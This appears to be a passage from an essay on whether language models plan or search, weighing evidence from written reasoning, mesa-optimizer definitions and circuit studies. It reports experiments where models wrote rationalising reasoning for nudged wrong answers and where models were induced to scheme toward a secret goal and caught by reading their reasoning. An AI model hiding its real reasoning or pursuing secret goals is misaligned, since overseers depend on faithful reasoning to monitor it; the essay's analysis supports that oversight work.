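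Text that looks like a search may not be one. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models frequently wrote out reasoning that justified it. Later work found the same in newer reasoning models. A reader of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's blog post on the rabbit study, compared this with rhyming, in that the model settles on the final number and then finds steps that lead to it. If so, the model chose its answer before it began writing, and the alternatives in the text did not influence the choice. Maar and colleagues count such cases as evidence of planning inside the network, which seems right, but the same cases make written backtracking weaker evidence that the model is searching in its text.

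The filler experiments by He and colleagues showed that reasoning models depend on their written steps, but not that those steps are a search. A more specific test would delete only the abandoned attempts. If the model then tried them again, the deleted text had been serving as the memory of a search. Researchers could also insert a false statement that a promising approach had failed, and see whether the model abandoned that approach. This would be the written equivalent of changing the Sokoban network's plans.

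Some researchers have doubted that language models can plan. Maar and colleagues mention several studies that found the models' written plans poor, and an argument that a system taking constant time per word can't reason in a principled way. The argument is somewhat convincing for a single forward pass, but a model that writes out its reasoning can use as many passes as it needs. Language models also proved theorems in 2026, which makes a general inability to plan hard to believe, even if other parts of the systems they ran in did some of the search.

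Models' written reasoning has also provided some evidence about goals. Hanna and Ameisen point to experiments in which researchers induced models to scheme, meaning to work towards a secret goal, and caught them by reading their reasoning. Those models used plans to pursue a goal, at least within one conversation. The experiments are much weaker evidence that training gives models a goal that persists across situations, because the researchers set them up to produce scheming.

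### Whether a written search is internal

Maar and colleagues call planning implicit if the plan is in a model's hidden activity and explicit if it is in the output. By this distinction, a search written in the output is not internal. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer is less clear on this point, because it requires the search and the objective to be inside "the system", which could mean the network alone or the network together with the text it writes.

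For the argument from simple architectures, a search that a reasoning model writes out should count as one that training produced. The model's weights determine which approach to propose, how to check it and when to give it up. These steps are not programmed by hand, unlike AlphaZero's tree search or a loop that runs a model a thousand times. The written text stores intermediate results, as paper does for a person multiplying two long numbers, and we still say that the person knows how to multiply.

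Two reservations apply to this evidence. People who explain their reasoning in print sometimes describe their false starts, so a model may have learned backtracking from human text, and reinforcement learning may only have made it more common. The designers also supplied the loop that lets the model read what it has written.

A search that a model writes out is also closer to Wentworth's general-purpose search than anything researchers have found inside a language model's forward pass. It can take any goal that someone can state in words, and the same model can look for a proof in one conversation and a cheap flight in the next. It is good evidence that the model can plan, but poor evidence that the model has a lasting goal, because the goal usually comes from the request.

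Someone who worries about hidden plans has reason to classify written search differently, because people can read it, interrupt it or change it, as long as the text reflects what the model is doing. The more important question for that person is how much a model can plan without writing anything down, and the evidence on that comes from fairly small models. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights, but the planning they did find increased with model size. They note that circuit studies of open models with more than 8 billion weights are still rare.
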